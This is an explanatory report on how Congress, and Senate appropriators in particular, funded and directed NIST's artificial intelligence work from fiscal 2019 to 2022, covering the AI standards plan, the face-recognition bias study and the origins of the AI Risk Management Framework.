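# How Senate appropriators funded NIST's artificial intelligence work, fiscal years 2019 to 2023

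## How Congress funds NIST and what a committee report can order

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, is the US government's measurement and standards agency. Its laboratories work on measurement, calibration and quality assurance for American industry, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2020). NIST also tests technology and helps industry write voluntary technical standards. In artificial intelligence (AI), for example, it runs the Facial Recognition Vendor Test, which measures how well face-recognition software submitted by developers works. NIST does not regulate, and when the House asked it to work on forward-looking building standards, negotiators cautioned in their explanation of the *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2020*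 that the request "neither directs nor authorizes NIST to undertake any regulatory action".

In August 2019 NIST published a plan for federal work on AI technical standards. In January 2023 it released the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary guide to managing the risks of AI systems. Congress funded this work, like most of what NIST does, through the annual Commerce, Justice, Science (CJS) appropriations bill. Each year the Senate Appropriations Committee wrote its own version of that bill, along with a much longer report telling the agencies what to do with the money. Whether an instruction in the report had any real force with NIST depended on the year and the wording.

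### From the request to the law

A US fiscal year begins on 1 October and is named for the calendar year in which it ends, so fiscal 2020 ended on 30 September 2020. The President starts the process by sending Congress a nonbinding budget request. The House and Senate Appropriations Committees each have a CJS subcommittee, which drafts a bill and a report explaining it. Leaders from both chambers then negotiate a single text, both chambers pass it and the President signs it. The negotiators also publish a joint statement with the law to explain the final sums and settle the differences between House and Senate. The amount in the law is called the enacted level. Congress finished after the fiscal year had begun in all five years from fiscal 2019 to fiscal 2023.

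For fiscal 2021, the Trump administration asked Congress to cut NIST's main research account by $102 million, or 13.5 percent, according to James (2021), in *Overview of FY2021 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*. Congress instead raised the account by $34 million from the year before, to $788 million. The House committee reported its CJS bill on 14 July 2020, and the House passed it on 31 July in a package with five others. The Senate committee never formally reported a bill, but its chairman, Richard Shelby, released drafts of all twelve yearly spending bills on 10 November to advance talks with the House. President Trump signed the final law on 27 December.

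Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, chaired the Senate's CJS subcommittee when it wrote its texts for fiscal 2019, 2020 and 2021. After Democrats took control of the Senate in January 2021, Jeanne Shaheen of New Hampshire became chair and Moran became vice chairman. They held those posts for the fiscal 2022 and 2023 drafts.

### One sum for the laboratories

Congress provides NIST's regular funding through three accounts. The largest, Scientific and Technical Research and Services (STRS), pays for the laboratories, including their AI work. The other two pay for help to manufacturers and for buildings. In fiscal 2020, STRS received $754 million of NIST's $1.034 billion.

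The Senate's CJS bill for fiscal 2020, S. 2584, has no line for AI. Its STRS paragraph appropriates a single amount for the "necessary expenses" of NIST, without dividing it among AI, cybersecurity, quantum physics or anything else. The conditions on that amount are administrative. One of them, which the Senate Committee on Appropriations repeated in its report, lets NIST move up to $9 million into a working capital fund. To find out what senators meant NIST to spend on AI, a reader has to look in the committee's report, and then in the joint statement to see what was kept.

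The guidance covers only a small part of the STRS account. The fiscal 2020 joint statement lists STRS items ranging from graphene and drones to pyrrhotite, a mineral that makes concrete crumble. The amounts it specifies total about $45 million, or 6 percent of the account, excluding a greenhouse-gas programme for which the negotiators only referred to the House's figure. The House and Senate reports added some detail, but NIST decided for itself how to divide most of the STRS money.

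### What binds NIST and what it obeys anyway

Only the text of the law legally binds NIST. It sets the total for STRS and the purposes of the account. The leading case on instructions in committee reports is *Lincoln v. Vigil*, which the Supreme Court decided unanimously in 1993. The Indian Health Service had used part of a lump-sum appropriation to run a clinical programme for disabled Native American children in the Southwest. In 1985 it closed the programme and moved the staff to other work, and families sued. The Court held that judges could not review the decision, because Congress gives an agency a lump sum so that it can shift money as needs change. The Court also said that statements in committee reports about how an agency should spend such a sum create no legal duty.

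The Court took that principle from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. In 1975 the GAO considered a protest against the Navy for choosing a different fighter aircraft from the one House and Senate negotiators had described in their report. It found that the Navy had broken no law. If Congress wants to restrict how an agency spends a lump sum, it has to write the restriction into the statute.

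Congress can give a table outside the law the force of law by adding a clause that refers to it. For the local projects that members requested in the agriculture part of the fiscal 2023 law, it put a clause in each account saying that the money "shall be for the purposes, and in the amounts" in a table in the joint statement, according to the *Congressional Record*'s *Explanatory Statement Submitted by Mr. Leahy* (2022).

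Neither of two passages that seem to make every instruction in the joint statement legally binding does so. Section 4 of the fiscal 2021 law gives the joint statement the same effect "as if it were a joint explanatory statement of a committee of conference", in the words of the *Congressional Record*'s *Explanatory Statement Submitted by Mrs. Lowey*. The fiscal 2023 law has the same section. But a conference committee's statement is only evidence of what Congress meant, so section 4 gives the joint statement no more force than that. Each year's joint statement also says that agencies "shall follow the directions" in it, but that sentence is part of the joint statement and has no more legal force than the rest of it.

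The law does give report language some indirect force through its rules on moving money. Section 505 of the CJS bill governs reprogramming, which *Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2020* (Senate Committee on Appropriations, 2019) defines as changing the use of funds from the specific purposes in "the bill and the accompanying report". An agency must write to the appropriators at least 15 days before it shifts more than $500,000 or 10 percent, whichever is less, between programmes, projects or activities. It must also give notice before it creates or relocates an office, whatever the amount. So NIST would have had to notify the committees before moving a large part of the $8 million that Congress added for AI in fiscal 2020 to other work. The joint statements also tell agencies not to cut or reprogramme any activity they mention without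 the committees' prior approval. Section 528 requires each agency to send the committees a spending plan, signed by its head, within 45 days of the law's enactment.

These rules govern spending and do little to enforce an order to write a document or run a consultation. NIST's reasons for complying with such an order are practical. The people who wrote it will also write next year's bill, see the spending plan and question the director at a hearing. The Supreme Court likewise noted in *Lincoln v. Vigil* that an agency that ignores what Congress expects may face "grave political consequences".

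Agencies do not always follow a report's instructions. In its fiscal 2020 report, the Senate committee said it was "deeply frustrated" with the International Trade Administration, another Commerce agency. The committee had rejected cuts to the agency's Global Markets unit three years in a row and was unhappy with how the agency had then used its money. The fiscal 2020 joint statement then set a minimum of $333 million for the unit. A year later, in text printed in the *Congressional Record*, negotiators rejected another proposed staff cut and told the agency to spend enough on salaries to fill its vacancies. Deadlines seem to carry even less force. In the agriculture part of the same fiscal 2021 text, the negotiators counted 57 reports from earlier years that the Department of Agriculture still owed them. These examples do not concern NIST directly, but they are a reason not to assume that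 NIST did something merely because Congress instructed it to in a report.

### How to read the wording

Appropriators use a few stock phrases to tell NIST how much to spend on an item. "No less than" sets a minimum, so NIST may spend more but should not spend less. "Up to" sets a maximum and leaves NIST free to spend very little, or arguably nothing. For graphene research, Congress called for no less than $1.25 million in fiscal 2020 and no less than the 2020 amount in fiscal 2021. By fiscal 2023 the wording was "up to the fiscal year 2022 enacted level", which no longer guaranteed a minimum.

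"Directs" and "shall" indicate an order, while "encourages" indicates a request that an agency can decline without defying Congress. The negotiators treat the verbs as different. In the fiscal 2023 text in the *Congressional Record*, they modified House language on a supply-chain database "to encourage" NIST to support the work from within available funds. "Within available funds" or "within the funding provided" means that the task comes with no extra money, so NIST has to pay for it from elsewhere in the account.

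The phrase "above the enacted level" causes the most trouble because it gives a change without the base amount. For plastics research, Congress provided $1 million above the 2019 level in fiscal 2020 and another $250,000 above the 2020 level in fiscal 2021. The programme therefore grew by $1.25 million over two years, but its total funding cannot be worked out from the two joint statements. Quantum information science also received increases at first, of $10 million and then $6.5 million, but the negotiators switched to a total for fiscal 2022. The *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2022*, provides no less than $49 million for quantum work, and the fiscal 2023 text provides no less than $54 million.

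The phrases can also be combined. In fiscal 2023 NIST received an increase "of up to" $5 million for modernising its measurement services, wording that capped the increase without stating the base amount. An authorization is a law that permits a programme and may name an amount for it. An authorized amount is weaker than any of these because the law provides no money.

### When Senate text counted

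A Senate instruction could matter to NIST only if the final agreement adopted it, and the way agreements did this changed after fiscal 2020. For fiscal 2020, the Senate committee formally reported its bill and explained it in Senate Report 116-127. The joint statement that year approved the language of both the House and Senate reports, except where the statement or the law changed it. Where both reports addressed a subject that the joint statement did not, agencies were to read them as consistent. A paragraph about NIST written by Moran's subcommittee therefore stood unless negotiators changed or removed it.

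For fiscal 2021, 2022 and 2023, the Senate committee released a draft CJS bill and an unnumbered draft statement instead of formally reporting a bill. The opening paragraphs of all three joint statements name only the House report as carrying "the same weight" as the joint statement.

| Fiscal year | Enacted level for STRS | Senate committee's text | Committee reports that the joint statement endorsed |
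|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $754 million | Senate Report 116-127 | House Report 116-101 and Senate Report 116-127 |
| 2021 | $788 million | Draft statement | House Report 116-455 |
| 2022 | $850 million | Draft statement | House Report 117-97 |
| 2023 | $953 million | Draft statement | House Report 117-395 |

After this change, a House instruction still stood if the joint statement did not mention it, but a new Senate instruction lapsed. Senate wording counted only if negotiators repeated it in the joint statement, which was then the document NIST had to heed. The Senate drafts still informed negotiators of the Senate's position. But an instruction that appears only in a Senate draft statement shows what senators wanted without placing NIST under even the usual political obligation. Where a Senate draft and a joint statement agree, this suggests Senate influence but does not prove it, because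 the House may have wanted the same thing.

House instructions still applied by default in fiscal 2022 and fiscal 2023, but in both years the negotiators rejected the House's funding levels for programmes within STRS, which funds NIST's laboratories, and set their own.

Older Senate language remained in use longer than the new drafts. Because Congress had adopted Senate Report 116-127 in fiscal 2020, later negotiators could revive parts of it by name. According to the *Congressional Record*, they told NIST for fiscal 2021 to keep following that report on helmet safety and the Facial Recognition Vendor Test. They were still citing it in the fiscal 2023 joint statement, on data protection and intellectual property theft, for two other Commerce agencies.

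## Fiscal years 2019 and 2020: the standards plan and the first money for AI

The Senate Committee on Appropriations gave NIST no instructions on AI for fiscal 2019. Its report of June 2018, Senate Report 115-275, has paragraphs for NIST on cybersecurity, quantum science, forensic science, graphene and football helmets, but none on AI. The committee supported AI that year by protecting the budget of the laboratories where NIST's AI researchers worked.

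The Trump administration had requested $573.4 million for STRS, about a fifth less than the $724.5 million the account received in fiscal 2018. The American Institute of Physics estimated that the request would eliminate about one-fifth of NIST's research base. The administration proposed a deeper cut for NIST as a whole, 47.5 percent according to the Congressional Research Service. The committee kept STRS at $724.5 million, $151.1 million above the request. It cut NIST's total by $161 million from the year before, all of it from construction.

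Congress settled on the same $724.5 million. A January 2019 version of the joint statement, the U.S. Congress' *Division B-Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2019*, rejected every cut proposed within STRS and guaranteed a list of programmes at least their 2018 funding. The list includes quantum science, cybersecurity and the office that coordinates NIST's standards work, but not AI. The final agreement could still have included an AI instruction, because negotiators could have added one in February and they let stand any House report language they had not changed. But neither the Senate report nor the January text set aside any money for AI at NIST.

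### What Executive Order 13859 asked for

President Trump signed Executive Order 13859 on 11 February 2019. The fiscal 2019 spending bill became law four days later, according to LegiScan's *US HJR31* (2019), so the order came too late to shape that year's budget.

The order launched a government-wide programme called the American AI Initiative, most of which concerned other agencies. NIST's task is in section 6(d) of the order, printed in the Federal Register as *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST, had 180 days, until 10 August 2019, to issue a plan for federal engagement in developing technical standards and related tools for "reliable, robust, and trustworthy" AI systems. The plan had to identify the government's priority needs for AI standards, the standards bodies that federal agencies should join, and the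 opportunities and challenges for American leadership in writing AI standards. NIST had to consult companies, universities and other outside groups.

The order provided no money. A president cannot appropriate funds, and section 10(b) made the whole order "subject to the availability of appropriations". Section 4 directed agencies that conduct or fund AI research to treat AI as a priority in their budgets for fiscal 2020 and later years, and to budget an "appropriate" amount, which it did not specify. The day after the signing, the American Action Forum's *What's in the New Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) listed the level of federal research spending among the big unsettled questions. STRS was flat for the year, so NIST had to pay for writing the plan out of its existing budget.

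NIST published a request for information on 1 May, just over 100 days before the plan was due, and received 97 comments. It held a workshop on 30 May, which about 215 people attended in person and 210 watched online. NIST released a draft on 2 July and took comments until 19 July. More than 40 organisations responded, according to NIST's *Plan Outlines Priorities for Federal Agency Engagement in AI Standards Development*. NIST submitted the final plan on 9 August, a day early.

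### What the AI standards plan contains

The plan, NIST's *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019), advises federal agencies on how to take part in developing AI standards. NIST defined standards as documents that a recognised body approves by consensus and that give common rules, guidelines or characteristics for an activity. In the United States, private organisations write most of them. Federal agencies contribute requirements and expertise, and may cite the finished standards in regulations or purchasing contracts. NIST warned that a standard written too early may not fit the technology, while one written too late may fail because companies have already built their products another way.

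NIST identified nine areas in which AI needed standards: shared vocabulary, the handling of data and knowledge, networking, how people interact with AI, metrics, methods for testing and reporting performance, safety, risk management, and trustworthiness.

Standards bodies were working in all nine areas, and approved standards already existed in every area except trustworthiness. Many of the approved standards came from older technologies, so the field was less mature than it looked. NIST's example for risk management was an international standard on information security. NIST judged that safety, risk management and parts of trustworthiness, such as explainability, were still in their "formative stages" and needed research before anyone could write sound standards for them.

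Trustworthiness covered accuracy, explainability, resiliency, safety, reliability, objectivity and security. The people NIST consulted broadly agreed that societal and ethical considerations belonged in AI standards, but NIST found it unclear how to include them, or whether there was enough scientific basis to do so. There was some consensus that the weight given to ethics should depend on the type, likelihood and consequences of the risk to people. NIST left decisions about acceptable risk to the owners and users of AI systems, within existing regulations and policies.

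The plan also covers the tools people need to apply a standard. A requirement that a system be accurate is of little use unless people agree on how to measure accuracy and have suitable data to measure it on. NIST therefore called for standardised data sets, testing methods, metrics, benchmarks, testbeds and auditing tools, along with documented use cases and tools for representing knowledge.

NIST already had long experience building such tools. Since 1992 it had run the Text Retrieval Conference, which supplies common data and evaluation methods so that research groups can compare their search systems, and more than 250 groups had taken part. NIST had also developed standard tests for emergency-response robots, which help buyers compare models. It acknowledged that each of these efforts served a single domain and that AI needed metrics and benchmarks for many more.

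For agencies deciding how far to involve themselves in a standards project, NIST described four levels of engagement:

| Level | What an agency does |
|---|---|
| Monitoring | Follows a standards project or a body's wider programme |
| Participating | Comments on drafts and contributes to important standards, perhaps as a committee observer |
| Influencing | Works directly with industry and international players and supplies expertise |
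| Leading | Convenes groups, edits standards or serves on a standards body's board |

NIST advised agencies to first work out how they might use AI, then check which standards existed and use any that were suitable. They should help develop new standards only where standards were missing or inadequate. NIST also advised them to favour projects that were open, inclusive and based on consensus, and whose results would not act as trade barriers or lock in particular products.

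The order called for NIST to identify the bodies that agencies should seek to join, but NIST deliberately did not single out any for priority. It explained that federal policy leaves that choice to each agency and that new standards projects were starting all the time. NIST did list the AI projects of many organisations in an appendix, including those of a joint committee of the two main international standards bodies and an ethics series from the engineering association IEEE.

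The plan ends with four recommendations to the federal government:

1. **Coordinate better.** A White House-level subcommittee on AI should appoint a standards coordinator to collect and share agencies' needs and plans. Agencies should train staff in standards work and reward them for it.
2. **Fund research on trustworthiness.** Agencies should develop metrics and data sets for measuring qualities such as reliability, and study how to standardise risk management.
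3. **Expand partnerships with the private sector.** These would include benchmarks, testbeds, open-source projects and wider access to government data.
4. **Engage internationally.** Agencies should promote American priorities, work with like-minded countries and track what foreign governments are doing.

NIST suggested lead agencies for about half of the specific actions. It listed the Department of Commerce, for which NIST would do the work, as a lead or joint lead on metrics, benchmarks, staff training and international cooperation. For research on standardising risk management, it suggested "research funding agencies" and did not name Commerce, although NIST later wrote the AI RMF. The recommendations have no cost estimates or deadlines, and carrying them out depended on agencies' willingness to act and on funding from Congress.

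### The Senate's first AI paragraph

The Senate committee issued its fiscal 2020 report, Senate Report 116-127, in September 2019, less than two months after NIST submitted the plan. It was the first of the committee's fiscal 2019 to 2023 reports to include a paragraph on NIST's AI work. The committee provided $8 million above the fiscal 2019 level to expand NIST's "ongoing AI research and measurement science efforts". It also directed NIST to develop resources that government, companies and universities could use to "train and test systems, model AI behavior, and compare systems".

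The committee ordered this work but did not say what the resources should be, when NIST should finish them or how to divide the $8 million among them. Training and testing a system requires data sets and test methods, and comparing systems requires common benchmarks and metrics, all of which NIST had been producing for decades. "Model AI behavior" is harder to interpret. It could mean simulating how a system will act or describing mathematically why it acts as it does, and the committee left NIST to choose.

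The tools in the Senate's order closely resemble those in NIST's plan, but the resemblance may only reflect the kind of work NIST already did. The committee did not mention the plan or the executive order, or tell NIST to carry out any of the plan's recommendations. It tied the $8 million to the administration's "Industries of the Future" initiative, a label for a group of technologies that included AI, quantum information science, advanced manufacturing and 5G. The money could still support research that the plan called for.

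The Senate committee's larger decision again concerned the whole STRS account, for which it recommended $753.5 million. The administration had requested $611.7 million, $112.8 million less than Congress had provided for fiscal 2019. The committee rejected several proposed cuts and closures, including a proposal to shrink or close NIST's Standards Coordination Office. The administration had proposed this even though it had ordered NIST to plan for American leadership in AI standards.

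### Following the $8 million

The administration itself requested the AI increase, within a much smaller laboratory budget. AIP's *Final FY20 Appropriations* notes that the enacted increase of $8 million met NIST's request.

The House committee issued its report first, on 3 June 2019. It proposed $4 million, half the requested increase, and gave NIST no specific task beyond supporting AI that might produce "transformative technologies and scientific breakthroughs". The Senate committee proposed the full $8 million and added its order on resources. *FY20 Appropriations Bills* (Ambrose, 2019) described both positions in October, after the fiscal year had begun without a final law.

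Negotiators published their agreement on 17 December. Under the heading "Industries of the Future", they adopted both chambers' AI language and provided $8 million above the 2019 level (Congressional Record, 2019). The Senate's order to build resources therefore carried over into the final agreement, subject to the usual limits of report language.

The table compares AI with two other research programmes in the same account. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and a plus sign marks an increase over fiscal 2019.

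| Item | Request | House report | Senate report | Joint statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRS total | 611.7 | 751 | 753.5 | 754 |
| AI | +8 | +4 | +8 | +8 |
| Quantum information science | +10 | at least +8 | +10 | +10 |
| Microelectronics | +10 | no amount | 5 | at least 2 |

Negotiators adopted the Senate's figure for AI but cut some of its others. They reduced its $5 million for microelectronics to a minimum of $2 million, and its minimum for graphene from $1.5 million to $1.25 million. The Senate's figures for AI and quantum science matched the administration's, which probably made them easier to defend. The House's figure for AI was $4 million lower, and that difference is a reasonable upper estimate of how much the Senate's position added to NIST's AI funding.

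The $8 million was about 1 percent of STRS and more than a quarter of the account's $29.5 million growth that year. It was much smaller than the $142.3 million Congress added to the administration's request for the account. An AI programme can lose more from a deep cut to its laboratory than it gains from a special increase, so the decision to reject the cuts probably mattered more to NIST's AI researchers than the AI paragraph did.

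Neither committee nor the negotiators stated how much NIST had spent on AI in fiscal 2019, so the fiscal 2020 total is unknown. For quantum science, however, AIP gives a base of about $30 million, which makes the fiscal 2020 total about $40 million. The executive order required agencies to identify their priority AI research programmes and estimate their spending on each within 90 days of receiving their appropriations each year. Those estimates went to the White House budget and science offices, but the order did not require agencies to send them to Congress.

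### Testing face recognition

The Senate committee also wrote a separate paragraph on the Facial Recognition Vendor Test, encouraging NIST to include a more diverse combination of demographics and environmental settings in its test data. The committee also wanted educational material, work on image-quality standards and more testing of ways to protect templates, the numerical descriptions that software makes from a face. It provided no money specifically for this work.

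Negotiators adopted the paragraph, with its request on demographics, in December. They also added a firmer instruction, directing NIST to continue its efforts to secure the personal information and other sensitive data used in the test.

Two days later, on 19 December 2019, NIST published a study of how face-recognition errors vary with race, sex, age and country of birth. Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from four government collections: police mugshots, visa applications, applications for immigration benefits and border crossings. The mugshots had race labels, but for the other collections the researchers mostly used country of birth, an imperfect substitute for race.

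They measured two kinds of error: false positives, in which the software matches photographs of two different people, and false negatives, in which it fails to match two photographs of the same person. A false positive could let a stranger unlock someone's phone or, in a police search, cast suspicion on an innocent person. A false negative might only make a traveller try again, but it could also let someone on a watch list go unnoticed.

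The largest differences were in false positives, in which an algorithm wrongly matches photos of two different people. In one-to-one matching, which checks whether a person is who they claim to be, many algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false positives for Asian and African American faces as for white faces. Among American mugshots, Native Americans had the highest false positive rates. Women generally had higher rates than men, though this gap was smaller than the racial one.

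False negatives depended more on the algorithm. Overall rates ranged from below 0.5 percent to above 10 percent, and the differences between demographic groups were often less than threefold. In the mugshots, Asian and Native American people had higher false negative rates than white and Black people, while in the poorer-quality border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean tended to have higher rates.

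The results varied among face-recognition algorithms. Several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the training data may matter, though the researchers did not test for causes. In one-to-many searches, which compare a face against a database, some of the most accurate algorithms showed no detectable difference in false positives between the groups tested. An agency buying such software would therefore need results for the specific algorithm and intended use.

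The study addressed the same concern as the Senate's paragraph, but the paragraph probably did not prompt it. NIST published the study less than three months after the committee's report and a day before the President signed the fiscal 2020 law. Testing 189 algorithms on more than 18 million photographs would have taken considerable preparation, and the vendor test was already well established when the committee encouraged NIST to expand it.

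## Fiscal years 2021 and 2022: Congress orders a risk framework

The order for an AI risk framework came from the House. The Senate's first AI instruction to NIST, in September 2019, concerned resources for training, testing and comparing systems. *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2021* (2020), the House Appropriations Committee's report on the House bill, has four paragraphs on AI at NIST, including one headed "Framework for Managing AI Risks".

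In that paragraph the committee argued that the government and outside organisations needed to coordinate so that AI projects would support "reliable, robust, and trustworthy systems". It directed NIST to set up a process, open to many kinds of outside groups, to identify the steps for developing a framework to manage risks to those qualities. NIST had 180 days from the law's enactment to set up the process and work out a timeline. It also had to give the committee "biannual updates" until the framework was finished and public.

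This is an order to plan a framework more than to write one. The committee set no completion date and did not say what the framework should contain or who should use it. NIST was to pay for the work out of its AI increase, which the committee set at no less than $10 million above the fiscal 2020 level. A year earlier, the committee had proposed only $4 million more for AI and attached no specific task.

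The wording suggests that the idea came from two earlier documents. President Trump used the phrase "reliable, robust, and trustworthy" in Executive Order 13859, and NIST's standards plan of August 2019 listed risk management among the areas that needed standards. Neither document required NIST to write a risk framework; the House committee gave it that task.

The committee praised the plan in a separate paragraph and encouraged NIST to carry out its recommendations "as appropriate". It directed NIST to develop a career path that rewarded federal employees for expertise in AI standards, and to study what foreign governments and standards bodies were doing. It directed the Department of Commerce to report on its progress with the plan. The committee also encouraged NIST to plan how agencies could work with companies on standards for data characterization, meaning consistent ways of describing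 what a data set contains.

### The Senate draft and the December agreement

The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft CJS bill, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2020), released in November 2020, gives STRS $786.5 million and, as usual, contains no amount for AI. The Senate's AI instructions for fiscal 2021 are unknown because the committee's link to the accompanying statement no longer opens and the statement's passage on NIST could not be found.

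In *Final FY21 Appropriations*, an analysis for the American Institute of Physics, Schwarber (2021) notes that negotiators used language from the Senate draft in the joint statement, but does not identify any of it as being about AI. In the text printed in the Congressional Record, the negotiators described the framework passage as "House language" that they had modified. Senators may therefore have shaped the changes, but the order originated in the House.

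| | House report, July 2020 | Senate draft, November 2020 | Joint statement, December 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRS | $789 million | $786.5 million | $788 million |
| AI, compared with fiscal 2020 | At least $10 million more | No amount in the bill; statement not found | At least $6.5 million more |
| Task on the framework | Set up a process to identify the steps for developing one | Statement not found | Set up a process for developing one |
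| Due within 180 days | The process and a timeline | Statement not found | The process |

The House and Senate proposals for STRS differed by only $2.5 million. The Senate draft proposed more for NIST overall, $1.05 billion against the House's $1.044 billion, but the extra money was for construction. The Senate proposed $98 million for construction and the House $85 million, and the final law provided $80 million.

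Negotiators strengthened the framework order. NIST now had to establish a process "for the development of an AI Risk Management Framework", the name NIST later used, so the work would end in a document and not just a list of steps. The negotiators also called the development process "multi-year", acknowledging that NIST would not finish within the fiscal year they were funding. They kept the 180-day limit for setting up the process but did not repeat the requirements for a timeline and regular updates, which probably still applied as unchanged House language.

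The negotiators cut the House's AI increase from $10 million to $6.5 million and gave quantum science the same increase. They also adopted the House paragraph on data characterization. President Trump signed the law on 27 December 2020, so NIST had until 25 June 2021 to set up its process.

### The defense act adds a legal duty

Five days after the spending law, the framework became a statutory requirement. Congress overrode the President's veto of the annual defense authorization act on 1 January 2021. Section 5301 of that act amended the law that governs NIST and gave the agency a permanent role in AI. According to NIST's *A Report to Congress*, the section told the agency to:

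- advance collaborative frameworks, standards and guidelines for AI;
- support a framework for reducing the risks of deploying AI systems;
- support technical standards and guidelines that promote trustworthy AI;
- support standards and guidelines for testing whether training data and applications are biased.

The section also directed NIST to develop a voluntary risk management framework with public and private organisations, including the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy. It gave NIST two years, until 1 January 2023. The framework had to provide standards, best practices and methods for developing trustworthy systems, assessing how trustworthy a system is, and reducing its risks. It also had to establish common definitions for many properties, including explainability, privacy, safety, fairness and bias.

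Section 5301 went well beyond the appropriators' order, which listed only reliability, robustness and trustworthiness and left NIST to define trustworthiness. The section explicitly required the framework to cover fairness, privacy and ethics. It also had legal force, which an instruction in a joint statement lacks, so NIST would have had to write a framework even if the spending negotiators had dropped it in December.

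The two orders probably developed at the same time. Both chambers had passed the defense bill by 11 December 2020, ten days before the negotiators' joint statement appeared in the *Congressional Record*. The negotiators could have known that a two-year deadline was coming when they described a multi-year process and named the AI Risk Management Framework, although they did not mention section 5301 in their AI paragraphs. They added some money to begin the work and an earlier first step, since the defense act set no date for starting consultations.

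### Why $6.5 million cannot be set against $64 million

Section 5301 authorized $64 million for NIST's AI duties in fiscal 2021, $70.4 million in 2022, $77.44 million in 2023, $85.18 million in 2024 and $93.7 million in 2025. These authorizations did not themselves provide any money.

The $6.5 million that appropriators gave AI for fiscal 2021 was an addition to whatever NIST was already spending on AI, while the $64 million that Congress had authorized was a total for the year. Comparing the two requires the fiscal 2020 base, which, as Schwarber points out, NIST's budget justification did not report. The base for quantum science was known, so the same $6.5 million increase could be expressed as a rise from $40 million to at least $46.5 million.

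A $6.5 million increase would have brought NIST's AI funding to the authorized $64 million only if the agency had spent $57.5 million on AI in fiscal 2020, considerably more than its quantum programme received that year. Appropriations therefore probably fell short of the authorized level, but the gap cannot be calculated from these documents.

Even if the base were known, the comparison would be inexact, because the authorization covers everything section 5301 requires, while the joint statement's increase is for "research efforts related to AI". NIST might count some projects under one description but not the other. The $6.5 million is also only a minimum.

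The authorized sum grows by $6.4 million from fiscal 2021 to fiscal 2022, which is a rough benchmark for the next increase that appropriators proposed.

### NIST reports on the standards plan

The joint statement does not include the House's order for a report on the AI standards plan, but the order remained in force because House language applied unless negotiators changed it. NIST complied in a report dated 1 March 2022, which it said responded to two requirements in the House report.

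NIST was late in answering at least one of the two orders. The House had ordered a report on career paths in AI standards "no later than 180 days" after enactment, and NIST missed that deadline, 25 June 2021, by about eight months. The other order, on the standards plan itself, called for a report "no less than 180 days" after enactment. Taken literally, that wording rules out an early report and sets no deadline, so NIST complied with it. The committee almost certainly meant "no later than", in which case both answers were equally late.

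The most concrete progress was in coordination. A White House-level subcommittee had appointed Elham Tabassi, chief of staff of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, as the standards coordinator that the plan called for. In April 2021, a new AI Standards Coordination Working Group began to convene representatives from across the government. Its tasks include coordinating official positions on draft standards and encouraging agencies to help write them.

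Tabassi sent agencies a questionnaire, and nearly all of them answered that AI was relevant to their operations or missions. Yet their direct participation in AI standards work was "minimal". Some agencies thought more involvement would be valuable but lacked the resources. Several explained that their needs depended on their own operations and differed widely, which made coordination difficult. The agencies consistently said they would need support from senior leaders to participate strongly.

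This was more than two years after NIST had urged agencies to engage more deeply and consistently. The plan relied on agencies to volunteer, and the survey suggests many had not. But agencies named some shared interests, including risk management, large data sets and common contract language for buying AI, and NIST said the working group intended to address many of the gaps.

NIST had made less progress on careers. It was working with the government's personnel office on an occupational series for AI, a formal job category with its own qualifications, and was facilitating reviews at several agencies. The House had asked for a clear promotion path, but in March 2022 the agencies involved were still reviewing their options.

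NIST had more work of its own to report in research. It had started projects on explainability, bias, security, user trust and evaluation, and had produced reports on how to evaluate users' trust and how to identify and manage bias. It was also running workshops to agree on key terms, which the framework would have to define. Much of the progress on partnerships, however, came from the National Science Foundation, which ran the AI research institutes and grant programmes that NIST described.

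Some items are also weak evidence that agencies were implementing the plan. Under actions taken on the first recommendation, NIST listed its new duties in section 5301 and an AI advisory committee. Both supported the plan's aims, but they were additional assignments created by Congress, not actions agencies had taken in response to the plan.

### The Senate asks for speed

By the time NIST sent this report, the Senate had written its own text on the framework. The Senate Appropriations Committee released its draft statement for fiscal 2022 in October 2021, after Jeanne Shaheen had taken over the CJS subcommittee. The committee proposed up to $15 million above the fiscal 2021 level for AI, with no guaranteed minimum. The full $15 million would be more than twice the $6.4 million by which the authorized sum grew that year. The committee also proposed up to $61.8 million for quantum science,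 which was also an increase of $15 million.

The Senate committee repeated its fiscal 2020 language on AI resources and face-recognition tests. It took its framework language almost word for word from the House's text of July 2020, including the sentences on American leadership and the need for coordination. The main change was that it told NIST to continue a process, not begin one.

The new material concerned the AI Act, which the European Commission, the EU's executive body, had proposed in April 2021. The act would impose binding rules on high-risk uses of AI. The Senate committee called the proposal "a first-of-its-kind effort" and reasoned that a NIST framework could help the United States, the EU and other trading partners agree on the technical basis for managing AI risks. NIST could influence the European rules only if it finished while they were still being written, so the committee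 called it "vital" that NIST consult outside groups and work "expeditiously".

The argument has some force, because two governments can have different laws and still use the same definitions and test methods, which would spare companies from testing a product twice. NIST's main strength was in that sort of technical work. But a voluntary American guide could not change a binding European law. Its influence would depend on whether European officials and international standards bodies chose to use it, and the committee did not explain why they would.

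The committee wanted NIST to report within 180 days of enactment on its consultations, its progress and its timeline for finishing the first version. The House had asked for a timeline in 2020, but the negotiators left this out of their modified order. The Senate did not propose a new completion date, and the legal deadline remained 1 January 2023.

### What the fiscal 2022 law provided

The Senate's AI proposal depended on a large increase for NIST's laboratories. In earlier years the committee had protected the STRS account from cuts the Trump administration proposed. The Biden administration instead asked for $915.6 million, 16 percent more than the account received for fiscal 2021, and the committee recommended $913.1 million.

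The Senate's proposed $125.1 million increase for STRS included $37.6 million for 20 projects at named outside institutions, almost all of them universities. Without these projects, the increase would have been $87.5 million. Institutions in Kansas, the home state of the subcommittee's vice chairman, Jerry Moran, were to receive $12.5 million, nearly as much as the maximum increase for AI. None of the 20 project descriptions mentions AI.

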